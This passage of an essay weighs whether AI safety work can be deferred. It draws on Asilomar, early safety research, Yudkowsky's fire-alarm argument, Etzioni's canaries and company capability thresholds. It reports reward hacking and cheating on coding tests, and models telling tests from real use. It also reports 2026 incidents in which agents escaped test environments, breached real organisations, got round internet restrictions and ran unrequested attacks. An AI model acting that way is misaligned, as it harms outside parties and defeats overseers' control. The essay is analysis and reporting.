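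Scientists noticed a possible danger, stopped, and wrote rules while there was still time. This example is hard to rely on because the danger turned out to be close to non-existent, and nobody knows whether the rules would have been good enough if it had been real. In Grace's illustration of how much this matters, a dangerous organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism gives people a stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

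The conditions were also unusually good for a pause. The field was small, and its top scientists led the effort. The National Institutes of Health paid for most of the research and could require grant holders to follow the rules. There was little commercial interest yet, and Berg thinks the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. AI companies today are in nearly the opposite position. Even at Asilomar, scientists tended to think that other people's experiments were the risky ones. Robert Pollack, who first raised the alarm with Berg, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

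Participants never agreed on whether the exercise had been worthwhile. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, later dismissed it as "a silly emotional response", according to the history of science magazine Distillations. By 1977 Berg called the political controversy that followed a nightmare, but he later judged that the guidelines had "proved remarkably effective", as quoted in Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*.

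We can't infer from two cases how often early action succeeds, particularly when Grace chose them because they already had a reputation for success. Few people write long studies of warnings that came to nothing, or of early efforts that failed and were forgotten.

### AI safety research from before 2020

Some early work on AI safety has proved useful. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five ways in which a machine learning system, such as a cleaning robot, could cause accidents. One was reward hacking, where the system finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its cameras. Naming the problem gave researchers a shared target, and developers still use the term. But they haven't solved the problem, and recent models have tried to cheat on impossible coding tests.

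Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the early work that developers have used most. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues wanted to train a system to do something that people can recognise but can't easily define. They showed a person pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asked which was better, trained a second system to predict the person's choices, and used those predictions as the reward. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The researchers had developed the method five years earlier, well before anyone knew that it would be used for chatbots.

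Critics think this success did harm. The method made language models much more pleasant to use, so it may have brought forward the commercial race that many safety researchers fear. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended the work as a basic step towards harder problems and argued that it had little effect on the race because other techniques would have done nearly as well. That argument is plausible, but it also weakens the case for the early start. If developers would soon have found something nearly as good, the people who began in 2017 saved them less time than it seems.

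MIRI put more of its effort into theory, such as how an ideal agent should make decisions when others can predict its choices. Developers don't appear to use this work to train current models. At the end of 2020, in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI said a separate research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

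Shah suspected in 2019 that many theoretical arguments were about kinds of systems that nobody would build, and the evidence so far supports him. Researchers who experimented on small learning systems developed methods that also worked on large ones. Soares could reply that a handful of theorists working for a few years is too little to test an approach he thinks might need decades, and that techniques for today's models may fail on much more capable ones. This can't be settled from the evidence so far, because nobody has yet had to align such a system.

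Early work also trained people, with mixed results. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later helped found Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers and also builds some of the most capable AI models.

### Whether anyone will hear an alarm

Anyone who puts off safety work needs to know when to start it. In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will show everyone at once that it is time to start.

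Yudkowsky's argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate mainly because they don't want to look foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed to leave. He expects AI to produce many warning signs, but none that will work like a fire alarm.

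He also says that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists in the field. Fermi's doubts in 1939 are a fair example. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, a reader objected that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away since before the reader was born. Both can be true, and if experts sometimes expect a technology far too early and sometimes far too late, their sense of its closeness is a poor warning sign.

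One commenter on the essay used a twenty-sided die to explain how advanced AI could arrive without warning. If you roll the die until you get a 1, you should expect to need twenty rolls. After thirty rolls without a 1, you should still expect to need another twenty, even if the next roll will be a 1. Advanced AI would arrive this way if it depended on a single discovery, but not if it takes many small steps, as Hanson expects.

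Yudkowsky has a good test for anyone who says it is too early to start. Suppose astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years. Someone who had a real plan to wait could produce a schedule of what people should do and how many years before the landing they should start each task. Someone without a schedule is probably procrastinating. B could pass this test, but few of the sceptics who defer the work have published anything like a schedule.

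Grace (2021) agrees with about half of the essay but thinks the idea of a fire alarm misleads people. Real fire alarms often fail to get anyone out. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing, and the person sitting with actors still stayed put. In her view, people usually respond to danger gradually. Evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others. Fear of looking foolish slows this response but doesn't stop it. As *Beyond fire alarms* summarises her argument, no single moment made it acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, COVID or nuclear weapons, but people took many precautions against all of them.

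Events since then fit parts of both accounts. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a guide to the debate, notes that people once proposed chess, Go, art and the Turing test as signs that AGI was near, and that most people did not take it as a sign when AI met each of these. The guide suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, again without general agreement that AGI was imminent, so Yudkowsky was right about this. But researchers' support for safety work has grown over the past decade, and by 2026 many of them wanted a slowdown, so Grace was right that people can change their minds without an alarm. Whether they do so quickly enough depends on how fast AI improves.

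### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, named the signals he would wait for in an MIT Technology Review article in February 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds whose collapse warned coal miners of gas. Until those signals appeared, he wrote, Andrew Ng was entirely correct to compare worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Once one appeared, he thought we would still have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

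Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, listed the beliefs that seemed to separate Etzioni from people who worry about AI risk, and most were about timing. Englander thought Etzioni would probably agree that the work should start if he expected human-level AI much sooner, or thought little time would pass between the warning and the AI's arrival. On this reading, Etzioni looks a lot like B.

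His canaries have done badly since 2020:

| Canary | What Etzioni asked for | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Dead, by late 2022 at the latest |
| Driving | Human-level driving | Dying: driverless taxis work well in chosen areas |
| Medicine | A doctor's abilities across a wide range of tasks | Dying: strong results in tests, but not across the whole job |
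| Learning | AI that frames its own learning problems | Dying: AI does much of the research, but people set its direction |

In the first and clearest case, Etzioni complained that Amazon's Alexa couldn't work out what "it" meant in a sentence about a trophy that was too large for a bag. Chatbots have handled questions like that for years, and this warning sign was already appearing when he wrote. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* pointed out that GPT-2 had raised the best score for language models on such questions from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. That closed over a quarter of the gap, apparently without changing Etzioni's opinion of how far away the milestone was.

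Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver in several American cities. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo, found fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers. But the cars drive only in areas Waymo has prepared for. In medicine, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared Google's AMIE system with 20 primary care doctors, using actors as patients, and found that AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. The consultations took place by text, which suits a chatbot better than a doctor, and AMIE couldn't examine anyone.

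Etzioni's learning canary matters most for the speed of further progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Neither company says that AI now decides for itself what is worth learning, which is roughly the ability Etzioni had in mind.

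In 2023, governments began to take the subject seriously, but support among AI researchers for giving safety research more priority barely rose. We would expect a sharp rise in support for safety work that year if the first sign had worked as an alarm.

The reply to Etzioni had also predicted a problem with his timetable. By his own account, human-level AI would be close once the canaries started dying, so it was odd to expect ample time as well. A reader of the reply added that some safety work is useful only if done very early, such as finding out which of several research paths would lead to AI that people can control. By 2026 the industry had largely chosen its path. Etzioni hasn't been proved wrong about having ample time, because most researchers don't think human-level AI has arrived. But nearly four years have passed since ChatGPT, and the off switches and red lines are still unfinished.

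### Deferral as company policy

AI companies have adopted a version of Etzioni's plan as official policy. Under a capability threshold, a company promises stronger protections once its models can do a specified dangerous task, and operates without them until then. This follows the deferral argument but sets the signal and the response in advance, which should make it much safer than a vague intention to act later.

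Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development.

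Companies have been fairly willing to say they have reached a threshold, even on incomplete evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI treated GPT‑5.3‑Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, February 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and that it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*).

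The people responsible for looking for the signal recognised it and acted before the release. This is a better outcome than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But Astra reached the Critical threshold only seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as having reached High. A two-year research project on controlling Critical models that started at High would have been less than a third finished.

The response was also milder than one might expect for a level called "Critical". OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the level, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests and fuller access for a small group of testers. Those restrictions may well be adequate against misuse by customers, but they are less relevant to what the model might do on its own. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September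 2026) reports that an early version with its cyber safeguards switched off carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for a previous model.

#### The pledge to pause

A threshold also works only if the company keeps its promise when that becomes difficult. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

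The change is reasonable in one respect: if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, less careful people may end up with the most advanced systems. But the company had rivals in 2023 too, and the pledge was meant for situations where keeping it would hurt. Anyone who was content to wait in 2023 because companies had promised to stop at the dangerous point was relying on a promise that lasted two and a half years.

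### The incidents of 2026

Misbehaviour by a real system is a different kind of signal, since nobody has to decide in advance what it will look like. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

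Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The tests dated back to April. An AI system had done something plainly dangerous, and for up to three months it was recorded in a log that nobody had read properly. People who assume that a warning will be recognised usually imagine a dramatic event that everyone can see.

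Once the companies understood what had happened, they did act:

| When | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| Reported 31 August | Anthropic had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
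| By 25 September | OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

(The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The September ones come from Press Trust of India and Reuters.)

The companies gave something up by pausing, and no law required them to. These pauses are the best evidence so far that action follows a warning. The last one is especially encouraging because OpenAI's internal tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, and the company held it back before public release.

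The cause of the pause at the end of September makes it less encouraging. OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. So the safeguards that OpenAI added in August didn't prevent another escape of the same general kind a few weeks later. Carlsmith warned that people might recognise a problem and still be unable to solve it, and a two-week pause leaves very little time for research that nobody finished beforehand.

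B could fairly answer that none of this was a catastrophe. Weaker systems misbehaved, people found out, and companies slowed down, as they are supposed to. That is true, and it should make everyone a little more optimistic about gradual progress. But these incidents were easy tests of the plan, because the agents left evidence that investigators could read and, as far as anyone has reported, weren't trying to stay hidden for long. The reports also cover only a few months at two companies and mostly describe the incidents themselves. We can't tell from them how other companies would respond, or how these two would respond if a rival were about to overtake them.

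### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments have the same problem with less information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evidence dilemma in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks, and about which safeguards work, comes slowly. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Waiting for better tests may therefore not help much. If that trend continues, the test results that a threshold depends on will become less reliable just as the abilities become more dangerous.

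Acting too early is also a danger. Asilomar's scientists paused promising research over a hazard that hardly existed, and Baltimore believes the worry about recombinant DNA drew attention away from natural bioweapons, which are probably still more dangerous. The scientists limited the harm by making rules they could relax as they learned more, and over the years they relaxed nearly all of them. Such rules suit people who are unsure, because a mistake delays research by a few years instead of restricting it permanently.

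The first edition of the safety report, from January 2025, described two ways of dealing with the dilemma. One is to set up early warning systems and agree in advance on measures that new evidence will trigger, as the companies try to do with their thresholds. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. When evidence is missing, development continues under the first approach and stops under the second. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% can easily prefer the second approach even if advanced AI is decades away, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will find that approach far too restrictive even if advanced AI is due next year.
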